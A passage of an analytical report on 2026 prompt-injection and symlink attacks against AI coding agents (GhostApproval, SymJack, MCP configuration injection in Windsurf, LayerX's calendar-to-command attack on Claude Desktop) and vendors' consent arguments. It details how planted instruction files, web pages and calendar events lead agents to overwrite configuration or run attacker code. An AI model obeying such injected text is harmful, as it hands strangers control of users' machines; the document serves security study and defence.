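This weakens one of Wiz's arguments against Anthropic's position. Wiz notes that "the majority of vendors" treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it, but the three it names, Google, AWS and Cursor, are only half of the six vendors. AWS's decision also has little bearing on the dispute, because Amazon Q wrote the file before asking the user, and AWS would have had to fix that whatever it thought about consent. Among the vendors whose users did approve the edit, two fixed the flaw and one rejected the report. That is still evidence against Anthropic's position, especially since Cursor issued a CVE,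 but it comes from only two companies.

Google owns Wiz, the company behind the research, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Wiz rated the flaw in Google's product critical, the same rating it gave Cursor's, so it doesn't seem to have favored its owner. But its praise for how Google handled the report should count for less than an outsider's.

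The vendors that fixed the flaw took about three months. Wiz reported it to Google on 26 February 2026, and Google released a fix on 22 May. Cursor received the report on 27 February and released its fix on 5 June, while AWS received it on 5 March and released its fix on 27 May. Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, received the report on 2 March but did not acknowledge it until 23 June. Anthropic received the report on 14 February and closed it as informative a day later.

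### What the model had noticed about the link

Wiz's most striking evidence is the reasoning that some agents display while they work. Wiz quotes this line from one agent: "I can see that project_settings.json is actually a zsh configuration file." (Zsh is the program that runs commands in many terminals.) The approval prompt that followed named only `project_settings.json` as the file to edit.

Wiz attributes that sentence to Claude Code in one part of its post and to Augment in another. The mix-up matters because Augment showed no prompt, so its reasoning had nothing to contradict. But Wiz also gives a second quotation from Claude Code, which refers to the file as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file". If that quotation is correct, Wiz's point about Claude Code still holds, but news reports that repeated the first quotation may have credited it to the wrong product.

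The argument would hold without either quotation. An ordinary program displayed the prompt, and it could have gotten the canonical path from the operating system without relying on the language model's reasoning. A model's remark about a link might be wrong or missing on the next run, but the operating system resolves the path reliably every time. Wiz therefore recommends that agents resolve links before displaying a prompt and show a clear warning if the real path lies outside the project.

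### SymJack: the user approves copying a video

Adversa published SymJack on 26 May 2026, six weeks before GhostApproval. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI. Adversa added OpenAI's Codex to the list the next day.

These agents read the project's instruction file when they start, and here it contains an instruction to prepare some documentation by copying media files from one folder to another. The agent asks permission to copy what appears to be a video, and the user agrees. The "video" contains configuration text, and the destination is a link to the agent's configuration, so the copy overwrites the agent's settings. The next time the user starts the agent, it launches an MCP server that the attacker chose.

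In TrustFall, Adversa's earlier attack, a user could in principle have found the malicious settings before trusting the folder. In SymJack, the configuration files that would hold those settings are empty at that point. A careful reviewer could still notice that a file in the documentation folder was a link, or that the video was really text.

Adversa writes that the attack takes one approval on a developer's machine, but in its step-by-step account of the Claude Code version, the user accepts the trust prompt, approves two file copies and restarts the program. These steps give users more chances to become suspicious than "one click" implies, but each looks harmless, so the prompt is still an inadequate warning. In automated builds, where agents often approve their own actions, Adversa says the same chain works without a person.

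In GhostApproval, the agent changes the file with its built-in editing tool. SymJack instead instructs the agent to run the system's copy command in a terminal, because this bypasses the checks for sensitive files in these products' editing tools. The approval prompt for a terminal command displays the command's text without determining which file it will change.

According to Adversa, the SymJack prompt displayed the exact command. Daniel Vaughan's blog post on SymJack nevertheless judges that the attack violates OWASP guidance, which says a consent dialog must display the exact command without truncating it. A vendor could follow that guidance and still leave the user unable to tell what the command would do, because its effect depended on a link that the command's text doesn't reveal.

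### The grounds on which vendors declined SymJack

Google classed SymJack as a self-attack on a computer where nobody else's account is at risk. Website operators have long refused some reports of attacks that require victims to paste hostile code into their own browsers, for a similar reason. The user already had permission to change that configuration file, so in Google's view the attack gave nobody a power the user lacked.

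This overlooks the person who wrote the project. The copy and restart let that person run programs on the developer's computer, which they could not do before.

Adversa compares Google's answer to the early reaction to ClickFix, a type of attack in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command on their own computers, usually to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Adversa says the security industry first dismissed these attacks and now counts them among the most common and dangerous. The comparison is a good reason not to ignore an attack just because the victim takes part, but a weaker reason to call SymJack a flaw in the agent. Adversa's case for that depends on how SymJack differs from ClickFix, because SymJack's deceptive explanation appears in the vendor's own prompt rather than on the attacker's page.

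OpenAI argued that no security boundary had been crossed because the user had approved the copy. It also called the attack theoretical, which is a poor description of something Adversa had demonstrated on Codex version 0.133.0. OpenAI may have meant that nobody had used the attack against real victims, but that affects how urgent a fix is, not whether the flaw exists. The argument about approval is more substantial, and Google makes it too.

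Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links. Anthropic relied on its exclusion for symbolic links and on the view that a user who trusts a folder takes responsibility for its contents. xAI and GitHub had not answered when Adversa last updated its post. Copilot CLI warned about links that led out of the project, but the warning showed the link's name or path, not its target. Copilot CLI gave no warning when the target was inside the project, as SymJack's was.

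In SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems*, Kevin Townsend sides with the vendors on the classification. He writes that SymJack is not a bug within the agents, which simply follow instructions, and that a user could stop the attack by refusing the copy. He then asks why anyone would refuse, since they see nothing that looks concerning. That question undermines his point about refusal, because being able to refuse gives users very little protection if they have no reason to do it.

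### Why Google and Cursor fixed one attack and declined the other

Google fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity on 22 May 2026 but declined the SymJack report, which Adversa published four days later. Google's self-attack argument can't explain the difference, because in both attacks the victim downloads a hostile project and approves an action. Neither Wiz nor Adversa reports any further explanation from Google, but the two attacks differ in ways that might have influenced its reviewers.

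GhostApproval changed a file outside the project. A vendor that has told users the agent stays in the project folder has a clear reason to fix this, whatever it thinks about consent. In Gemini CLI, SymJack overwrote a settings file inside the project, so the agent never left the folder the user had trusted. The harm came later, when the agent loaded the new settings.

The other difference is the copy command. When an agent edits a file with its own tool, the vendor's program performs the edit and has the path. For a terminal command, the program would first have to determine what the command will do. That is fairly easy for a plain copy but impossible in general, because a command can start a script that does anything. Google may not have wanted to be responsible for describing what commands do. The reports also concerned different products, an editor in one and two terminal programs in the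 other, and Google may have given them to different reviewers.

Cursor treated the two reports more consistently than the labels suggest. Wiz had reported GhostApproval to Cursor in February, which may be why Cursor called SymJack a duplicate, though Adversa doesn't name the earlier reporter. Cursor released a fix and a CVE ten days after Adversa's post, and it never claimed that the user's approval excused the flaw. Neither Wiz nor Adversa says whether the fix also covers copies made through the terminal, so Cursor users can't assume that it stops SymJack.

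### When Claude Code began to warn about links

Anthropic rejected both reports, yet Claude Code now warns about links in at least some situations. Critics have treated this as a silent admission, but the dates don't support so simple an explanation, and some accounts conflict.

| Claude Code version | Date | Account of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.32 | 5 February 2026 | Anthropic says it added a link warning for file edits |
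| 2.1.42 | Reported to Anthropic on 14 February | Wiz lists this version as affected |
| 2.1.128 | Before 6 May | Adversa finds no warning for copies into the agent's configuration |
| 2.1.129 | 6 May | Adversa finds warnings for some targets |
| 2.1.173 and later | By 8 July | Wiz says links are resolved and sensitive files trigger a warning |

On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic gave Wiz its date for the warning. Until then, Anthropic had only declined to comment on whether Wiz's report had led to the warning, in what Anthropic said was an automated reply. If that date is right, Wiz's report can't have caused the warning.

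Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic was working on links at the time. On 6 February it published an advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026), about links that let Claude Code read files the user had forbidden. The advisory credits an outside researcher and concerns a different check, so it doesn't confirm the warning, but it does show that Anthropic already knew about problems with links when Wiz wrote a week later.

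Adversa's observations are compatible with Anthropic's date because Anthropic was describing the dialog for its editing tools, while SymJack used a terminal command. Claude Code may have warned about edits from February but not about copies until May. claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.129* gives 6 May as the release date of the version in which Adversa first saw a difference.

That difference was smaller than Adversa's summary makes it sound. The summary says Claude Code now shows the real destination of a write, which "closes the specific deception this attack depends on". Adversa's own comparison of the two versions describes four cases with mixed results:

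- For the user's global configuration, version 2.1.129 displayed the real path with a strong warning.
- For the project's `.claude` folder, it said that Claude was trying to access that folder.
- For the project's MCP file, it warned that the file was sensitive but displayed the link's path.
- For a private login key outside the project, it displayed no main warning. The name of the real folder appeared only in a second answer, which offered to always allow access to it.

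A user who chose the plain "Yes" in the last case could easily miss the only text that revealed the danger. Adversa calls the patch partial and the overall status "not fixed". That assessment fits Adversa's detailed results better than its summary does.

It is unknown whether Adversa's report prompted the May change. Adversa built its first demonstration on version 2.1.114, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 18 April. If Adversa sent its report soon afterwards, Anthropic had at most eighteen days before the May release, which is enough time for a small change to a prompt. Adversa also says the change came a few weeks after the rejection. But Anthropic could equally have been extending its February warning to terminal commands.

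The conflict between Wiz and Anthropic over version 2.1.42 is harder to resolve. Anthropic says the dialog for file edits had contained a link warning since version 2.1.32, but Wiz says the same dialog in 2.1.42 asked only whether to edit `project_settings.json`. The February warning may have covered only some links, or Wiz may have recorded a different version from the one in its screenshots. Wiz may also have used Claude Code inside an editor while Anthropic was describing the terminal program. The companies' published accounts don't settle the matter, but a new test of versions 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 in both interfaces could.

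Anthropic's first reply doesn't help its case. When Anthropic placed the attack outside its threat model on 15 February, it didn't mention that Claude Code already had a warning for exactly this situation, which would have been a more persuasive answer. The reviewer may not have known about the warning. In *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, clinesec criticises Anthropic for first disputing the framing and assigning responsibility to the user, so that the fuller story came out only after a public write-up and press questions.

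Anthropic tightened a related check in June. VibecodedThis's *Claude Code 2.1.160 Guards Shell Startup Files and Build Configs Before Writing* reports that the 2 June release added prompts before the agent writes to shell startup files or to build configs that can run code. The new prompts apply in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Under Anthropic's bounty policy less than a month earlier, users who chose that mode were responsible for the consequences of such edits. Anthropic can evidently protect users from something it considers their responsibility, so a new warning is weak evidence that it has changed its view of who is to blame.

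### The extension for Visual Studio Code

Another report, from November 2026, suggests that the warnings didn't reach all users. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, relays the claims of a security researcher whose findings had appeared in the security publications GBHackers and Cyberpress. The researcher tested Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code, which has more than 30 million installations. The extension asked to write a file in a folder called `helpdocs`, but the prompt didn't show that the folder was a link to a location outside the project. Claude Code's terminal program shows the real destination, but the researcher says version 2.1.322 of the extension still did not.

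If this is correct, Claude Code treated the same action differently depending on where the developer ran it. That also makes it more plausible that Wiz and Anthropic were looking at different interfaces in February, though an observation from November can't prove they were.

Anthropic again closed the report as informative. According to 송, it said that the approval prompt was a sufficient safeguard by itself, that the details shown in the prompt were not part of the security control, and that symbolic links were outside its threat model for permissions. 송 received these statements second-hand, so the exact wording is uncertain. As reported, they go further than Anthropic's reply to Wiz, which relied on the user's decision to approve. They imply that this decision counts even if the prompt gives the wrong location.

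It is hard to see what such a prompt would protect. Users who can't rely on the displayed path have no basis for deciding which edits to approve, except perhaps a general sense of whether the agent should be editing anything at that moment. Anthropic's documentation tells users to review proposed changes before approving them, and that review would include the path.

The researcher also objected that the bounty program's public description did not exclude symbolic links. The exclusion cited against SymJack was on a page of Anthropic's earlier disclosure program, which closed in May, so the researcher may well be right about the current text.

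### Whether trusting a hostile folder already settles the matter

The vendors' best argument is that someone who decides to work with a hostile project gives its author many opportunities to attack, and a better prompt removes only one of them. Even if Claude Code had displayed the real path and the developer had refused the edit, a build script in the same project might have added the attacker's key to the same file when the developer ran it an hour later. If vendors treated every such opportunity as a vulnerability, they would publish many advisories without making that developer much safer.

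As with TrustFall, this argument is weaker for developers who open a project only to find out whether it is safe. It also assumes that the folder was already hostile when the user trusted it. The researcher cited by 송 describes a shared project in which an attacker takes over one engineer's account and adds a malicious link, which colleagues receive the next time they sync. Their decision to trust the folder was reasonable when they made it, and nothing prompted them to reconsider.

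The same researcher asks why Claude Code requests approval for a write through a link if trusting the folder already covers every link inside it. Anthropic could answer that the prompts are meant to catch the model's mistakes, not to stop hostile projects. That position is coherent, since a prompt can help when an agent misunderstands a request even if an attacker can get around it. But users need to see the correct path to catch mistakes too, because a harmless link can lead an agent to change a file nobody meant it to touch. On this view, the misleading path would still be a defect, though an ordinary one that requires no security advisory.

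Anthropic has also accepted vulnerabilities that require the user to open a hostile project. One, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607*, let an attacker use links to overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside Claude Code's sandbox, provided the user downloaded a malicious project and ran Claude Code on it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. It would not have deserved a CVE if trusting a hostile folder meant giving up all protection against it.

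OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* describes another accepted flaw. A command inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project, and Claude Code, which ran outside the sandbox, would then write through the link without asking. Neither could have written there on its own. Anthropic could say that both cases concern the sandbox, which it promises to enforce regardless of what the user trusts, and could say much the same about files that users had explicitly forbidden. In Anthropic's practice, trusting a hostile folder makes the user responsible for whatever they approve afterwards but doesn't cancel the sandbox or the user's prohibitions, which is a narrower position than "the user has already lost".

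One later fix does not fit easily even with that position. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 stopped the file tools from following a link swapped in after the permission check, because the agent could then read or write "outside the approved location". Anthropic presents this as a bug fix, not a vulnerability. But the phrase implies that permission applies to a location, and that a change elsewhere exceeds it. In the GhostApproval prompt the link was there from the start, so the program had a better chance of detecting it than in the case Anthropic fixed. Either way, the user agrees to a change in one place and the agent makes it in another.

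### Whether approval of a false description counts

The dispute is over what the developer approved. Wiz argues that consent needs accurate information. A developer who approves an edit to `project_settings.json` hasn't agreed to change the list of keys that can log in to their computer, because nobody asked them about that list.

This doesn't require a prompt to explain everything, since any prompt omits some consequences. A developer who approves `npm test` without reading the script still knows which command will run, and can read the script to learn more. But if an edit prompt names one file and the agent changes another, the prompt misinforms the user about what they are approving and gives them a reason not to check further.

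The prompt is for a person deciding whether to allow a change, and most people would take the name it shows to identify the file that will change. A vendor might reply that the name was not false, since the project did contain an entry called `project_settings.json` and the agent did write to it. That is correct as a description of the file system, but it does not prevent the misunderstanding. The vendor's program is in a much better position than the user to do that, because the attacker creates the link and the user sees only what the program displays.

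SymJack is less clear because the user approves a command and the agent runs exactly that command. A vendor can't promise to describe everything a terminal command will do. But it can resolve the destination of a simple copy, and Adversa recommends that agents apply the same checks to common file commands as to their own editing tools. Claude Code's changes in version 2.1.129 show that this is at least partly practical. An attacker could respond by putting the copy inside a script, where the agent would no longer detect it. The vendor could then argue more convincingly that the prompt had shown all it reasonably could.

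Accurate paths won't protect everyone, because some developers won't recognise the name of a sensitive file and others will approve the edit without reading it. But these users have at least had a fair chance to refuse, so the vendor has a basis for arguing that they are responsible, which it lacked in GhostApproval.

Until the extension changes, the researcher cited by 송 advises users to copy the path from each prompt into a terminal and run `realpath`, which prints a file's real location. This works, but users have to check every prompt because nothing in the prompts shows which ones involve a link, and the great majority don't. The extension could run the same check itself before each prompt.

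## Permission given earlier: configuration edits and installed extensions

In GhostApproval, the user approved an edit and the agent immediately changed the wrong file. In two other disputes from 2026, the vendors relied on permission users had given before the harmful step. In one, users had accepted a change to a configuration file, which then caused the agent to start a program. In the other, users had installed a tool that runs commands, and Claude later used it because of an instruction in a calendar entry.

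The security company OX Security published the configuration findings in April 2026. LayerX, which sells browser security, had published the calendar attack in February.

### From a web page to a running program

An agent starts a local MCP server by running whatever command is in its configuration file. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* criticises this design, which Anthropic considers a secure default. The advisory also reports that injected text can make an agent edit this file, which lets the attacker choose the command.

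OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes an attack on Windsurf. A developer visits a website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf contacts the site, the site sends it different content, including an instruction to add an MCP server. Windsurf edits its configuration without first showing the developer the change, and the new server starts at once.

OX Security found the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these products require at least one user action before the file changes. OX Security writes that this is not a vulnerability by the vendors' standards, because the user "had to explicitly allow the file modification". It objects that the user may not know what the new configuration contains or what it is for.

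### What the products asked and what the vendors answered

Few of the vendors' own words are public. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* relays several replies that OX Security received, but those from Google and Cursor are so brief that they may be summaries rather than quotations.

| Product | Permission before the configuration changed | Vendor's answer | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
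| Windsurf | None | None reported | |
| Cursor | The user had to accept the edit | By design | flyingpenguin |
| Gemini CLI | At least one user action | Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned soon | flyingpenguin |
| Claude Code | At least one user action | Report declined; Anthropic's quoted reply concerns MCP in general | OX Security, flyingpenguin |
| GitHub Copilot | At least one user action | Report declined; no wording given | OX Security |

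Google conceded more in its answer than Cursor did, but OX Security lists both among the vendors that dismissed its findings as expected behaviour, and neither company promised a fix.

The advisory doesn't include the wording of any of these prompts. The user could have found the new command if a prompt displayed the whole edit, but had no way to tell that a program was about to start if it displayed only the file name.

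Copilot used to have flaws much closer to Windsurf's. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how injected text could make the agent edit a project's settings so that its actions were approved automatically. That flaw received a CVE in 2025. AI Era's *CVE-2025-62453* describes another route, in which the editing tool saved changes to disk before the user could approve or reject them. Visual Studio Code reloaded the MCP configuration as soon as it changed, so an attacker's command ran before any review dialog appeared. If the dialog had appeared in time and the user had accepted the edit, vendors today would attribute it to the user.

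### What the Windsurf CVE establishes

It is unclear whether Windsurf's vendor accepted the report behind this CVE, though a CVE often means that the vendor has. NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026) lists MITRE as the source of the Windsurf entry. MITRE runs the CVE system and can assign an identifier without the vendor's agreement. In the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), the vendor and product fields contain only "n/a".

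There is no sign of a fix either. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists the Windsurf flaw as "Reported" and several others as "Patched". According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, the company acknowledged an earlier set of reports in mid-2025 but then answered no questions about fixes.

OX Security says Windsurf alone received a CVE because the attack on it required no click, and MITRE's entry includes no explanation. The absence of a click doesn't guarantee a CVE, however, since AWS fixed a similar flaw in Kiro without issuing one.

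"Zero-click" also needs qualifying, because the developer had to copy a prompt from the attacker's website. NVD more carefully describes the commands as running "without further user interaction" once Windsurf processes the attacker's content. OX Security lists both Windsurf and Cursor as open to zero-click attacks in its findings, but says in its FAQ that only Windsurf was.

vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.0, calculated on the basis that the attack needs no user interaction. If the scorer had counted the copied prompt as interaction, the CVSS formula would have given 7.3, which is still in the "high" band. OX Security calls the flaw critical, a label that starts at 9.0. The listed score treats the attack as local, and treating it as one that arrives over the network would raise it to 9.4.

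The attack on Windsurf would have failed if the user had not copied the prompt, but nobody has argued that copying it was consent to a new MCP server. Clicking "accept" in Cursor also contributes to the attack, but Cursor treats the click as permission. Unlike Windsurf, Cursor asked the user a question, and how far the click counts as consent depends on what it asked.

### What accepting an edit permits

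Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company, makes the best case against singling out MCP in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. He points out that developers' machines have long contained files whose contents are run as commands. Installing an npm package can run a command stored in the package's settings, and Git runs scripts in its hooks folder. If a file is a vulnerability merely because it contains a command, most development tools are vulnerable.

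He thinks the useful question is how strong the approval step is in each case. He rates MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor as medium because the user must approve each server and restart the program. That rating is more generous than Adversa's TrustFall results would support. In those results, Cursor's command-line agent started a project's servers after one general trust prompt, though the two accounts may describe different Cursor products.

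One of Hirschberg's own examples weakens the "by design" answer to the configuration attack. Git is supposed to run scripts from its hooks folder, but in 2024 a flaw let a malicious project write into that folder while the user was downloading the project. The flaw received a CVE with a score of 9.0. Hirschberg distinguishes the folder's normal behaviour from the flaw that let untrusted input reach it. By the same distinction, an agent can normally start the servers in its MCP configuration, but it is a problem if text on a web page can add one. Nothing prevented this in Windsurf, while the other four products relied on the user to reject the edit.

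Hirschberg agrees that agents have changed the risk. The designers of these files assumed a person would review them before a tool acted on them. When an agent writes the file and the program loads it, the approval prompt may be the only review.

An edit prompt is a poor way to get permission to run a program. Most files a coding agent edits do nothing until somebody runs them, so a developer can accept a doubtful change and review it later. But when the edit adds a server to an MCP configuration, the application may start that server immediately. A developer who saw the command and knew it could run right away has made a real decision to allow it. If the developer saw only a request to update `mcp.json`, they agreed to a change of text, and it is hard to infer from that permission to run a stranger's program.

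Vendors could ask about the two things separately. Hirschberg recommends the approach of direnv, a tool that loads a folder's settings into the terminal. The user approves the exact contents of the settings file, and any later edit requires a new approval. An agent that worked this way could still edit its MCP configuration, but it would have to show the user the new command before running it. An attacker could hide harmful code in the program the command starts, as with `npm test`, but the user would at least know that something was about to run.

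### A calendar entry that ran a program

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's chat application for personal computers, and some of its users never write code. They can add desktop extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that combines a connector that reads Google Calendar with Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer.

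The researchers created an event called "Task Management". In its description, they wrote instructions to download a project from GitHub and run its build file, without hiding or disguising the text. The user then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude downloaded the project and ran it, and according to LayerX, no confirmation prompt appeared.

Agents generally feed each tool's result back to the model, which then chooses the next tool. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes this loop in Visual Studio Code, which adds each result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In LayerX's test, the calendar event's text entered the conversation this way, and the model responded by calling Desktop Commander. LayerX found no fixed rule in Claude Desktop that would have stopped calendar data from leading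 to a command.

LayerX estimates that the problem affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but it doesn't say how many people have this combination of tools. The attack only works if the victim has both tools and makes a vague request to act on calendar events. The attacker must also be able to add an event to the victim's calendar, for example by sending an invitation.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the user must also have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic had told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because Claude Desktop's MCP integration is a local development tool and users choose which servers to run. In a fuller statement to CSO Online (*Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE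 vulnerability” by running with full system privileges*, 2026), Anthropic said that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing security controls.

### The dispute over consent and severity

LayerX says the attack happens without the user's awareness or consent, and its report doesn't mention any permission to skip prompts. Both accounts could be accurate. A user who once told Claude to stop asking about Desktop Commander would see no prompt during the attack and might have forgotten giving that permission.

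The missing detail affects LayerX's comparison with other products. Its researcher Roy Paz told CSO Online that he had also tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. He said these ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions, while Claude's extensions may not. That would be a serious criticism if all four products were tested with their default settings. If the testers had turned off permission prompts only in Claude Desktop, the difference would mostly reflect that choice. Repeating the test with default settings could resolve this.

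Standing permission is probably common. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports a similar problem that Invariant Labs, a Swiss research company, found in another MCP server. The company's researchers said developers could avoid the attack by checking each action, but suspected that many choose "always allow".

LayerX and Anthropic also seem to describe the extensions' isolation differently. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a summary of a news report, notes that the extensions are marketed as sandboxed and offer permission controls. LayerX says they run without a sandbox and with full privileges. A critic quoted by Briefly concedes that Anthropic may put the extensions in a container, but says this falls well short of a real sandbox. In LayerX's test, the program ran despite any isolation Claude Desktop had.

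LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0. Paz assigned that score himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and BeyondMachines reports that the flaw has no CVE. That score is for an attack that needs no user interaction, although LayerX's test started with a user's request. Counting that request as user interaction would give a score of 9.6 under CVSS version 3.

Under CVSS 3.1, scorers should assume that a product is already in the configuration the attack requires, so the amount the victim must have set up beforehand affects the score less than one might expect. A high score therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's objection that users are responsible for choosing that configuration.

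### Why a missing click led to different results

Neither Windsurf's users nor Claude Desktop's users in LayerX's test saw a prompt. The Windsurf flaw received a CVE, but Anthropic said the Claude Desktop problem was outside its threat model. The outcomes differ partly because different organisations made the decisions. MITRE recorded the Windsurf flaw, while Anthropic judged a report about its own product.

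The products may also have differed in why no prompt appeared. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that Windsurf changed its MCP configuration directly by default. Anthropic says Claude Desktop would have shown a prompt if the user had not turned prompts off. A vendor is more responsible for a default than for a setting the user changed, and Anthropic's bounty policy applies the same reasoning to people who let Claude Code accept its own edits.

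But together the two answers leave little that a vendor will accept as its own fault. The vendor says the user approved the action if they clicked a prompt, and approved the setup if no prompt appeared because they had once allowed a tool to run without one. That leaves cases where the program should have asked and didn't. Those are important, and vendors do fix them, but fixing them would not have stopped the attack in either dispute if the user had given the permission the vendor describes.

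### Whether installing a tool counts as consent

Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. This advice has merit, since Desktop Commander exists to run commands and anyone who installs it should expect it to do so. Someone who also turns off its prompts has chosen convenience over an available safeguard. An ordinary program with the same privileges could do as much damage, and people don't usually blame the operating system's maker for the damage done by a program they installed.

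Installing these extensions differs from installing ordinary software in where the danger comes from. With ordinary software, the main question is whether to trust its makers, which a careful user can look into before installing it. In LayerX's test, neither the calendar connector nor Desktop Commander was malicious, so checking their makers would not have helped. The harmful instruction came from the author of a calendar event, who may have written it long after the user installed the tools.

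Installing an extension shows that the user wants Claude to be able to run commands, but not that they want other people to choose those commands. A user who turns off approval prompts takes on more risk, including the risk that Claude misunderstands a request. Whether they also accept the risk that Claude follows a stranger's instructions depends on what they could have known when they changed the setting. If the setting came with a warning that text in emails or calendar events could cause commands to run unchecked, Anthropic could reasonably claim that the user accepted this risk. Anthropic doesn't mention such a warning in any of its published replies to LayerX.

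The request makes the case less clear than LayerX suggests. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood "take care of it" as a request to sort out the schedule. But the event was called "Task Management" and listed tasks, and people do write tasks for themselves in their calendars. If the user had written this one, they might have wanted the build to run. Claude would have had to consider who created the event, and the program could help by passing that information to the model or checking it before a command runs.

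Anthropic's description of the product as a "local development tool" also seems too narrow for an application with one-click extensions and a calendar connector. A professional developer might reasonably be expected to understand what unrestricted command access means, but someone who wants help with meetings has less reason to.

### Whether a vendor can police every combination

LayerX recommends not using MCP connectors where security matters until vendors add meaningful safeguards. Roy Ben Alta, a former AI director at Meta who now runs Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that this kind of criticism misses the point. He said the purpose of an autonomous agent is to chain actions, so companies should control which extensions their employees install. He also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a security adviser, doubted that one vendor could do this well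 without a common standard.

Fifty extensions form 1,225 possible pairs, before counting longer chains, and Anthropic can't test each combination for every way a stranger might misuse it through injected text. Many combinations are also harmless or useful. For example, a rule that never let calendar data lead to a command would prevent users from scheduling their own backups.

A vendor could instead label each tool by whether it reads text that outsiders can write and whether it can run commands or change important data, which requires fifty assessments rather than the 1,225 needed to judge every pair. Claude Desktop could then ask the user before a tool runs commands in a conversation that already contains outsiders' text, even if the user had allowed that tool to run without prompts. LayerX similarly wants users to give explicit, informed consent at least once before calendar data reaches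 a tool that can run code.

Asking the user "at least once" may not be enough, since a user who agreed when the event was harmless would get no warning about the next one. Asking every time would protect more people but would bring back many of the prompts they had turned off. Some tools would also be hard to label, and an extension's author might label one wrongly. Paz expected the fix to take weeks and require a full redesign.

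A sandbox around Desktop Commander would limit the damage whichever connector delivered the malicious text, so Anthropic would not have to predict dangerous combinations. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, which undermined the defence that agents simply work this way. Users could still turn on unrestricted access, and Anthropic could then argue more convincingly that they had chosen the risk.

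## How much protection user approval gives

When a vendor defends itself by saying that the user approved an action, it assumes that the user could have recognised the danger and refused. Anthropic has measured how people respond to Claude Code's permission prompts, and its results are mostly evidence against that assumption. The approval rate, which Anthropic has quoted in several posts, is the weakest of this evidence.

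### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeated the figure in May and attributed it to usage data. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or prompts these rates cover, or over what period.

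The rise from 93% to 97% may have occurred because a different group of users was answering prompts in August, rather than because users became less careful. Auto mode had been available to every Claude Code user since July, and anyone who switched to it stopped answering most prompts.

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but Anthropic also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve.

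A user's approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests they reject. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and a user approves 97% of the total, rejecting 300. Those 300 could include all 10 dangerous requests, along with 290 harmless ones the user didn't want for other reasons, or they could all be harmless.

Careful reading is hard to keep up. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and checking each takes ten seconds, the user spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request. They also learn from the 999 harmless prompts that the next one will probably be harmless too.

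According to Anthropic, users reject 3% of single actions but 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. People seem to engage more with plans, but they can tell Claude what to change when they reject one, so many of these rejections are probably ordinary editing. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that users would spot an attack in a plan.

Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal program had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. The calendar dispute involved a different product, but these figures suggest that the kind of standing permission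 Anthropic relied on in that case is common.

Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way is sensible for catching an agent that has misunderstood a task. However, it gives little protection against an attack that copies a password file in a second or two, because the user sees the problem only after the file has been copied.

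### What testers did with a dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run even if the tester approved it.

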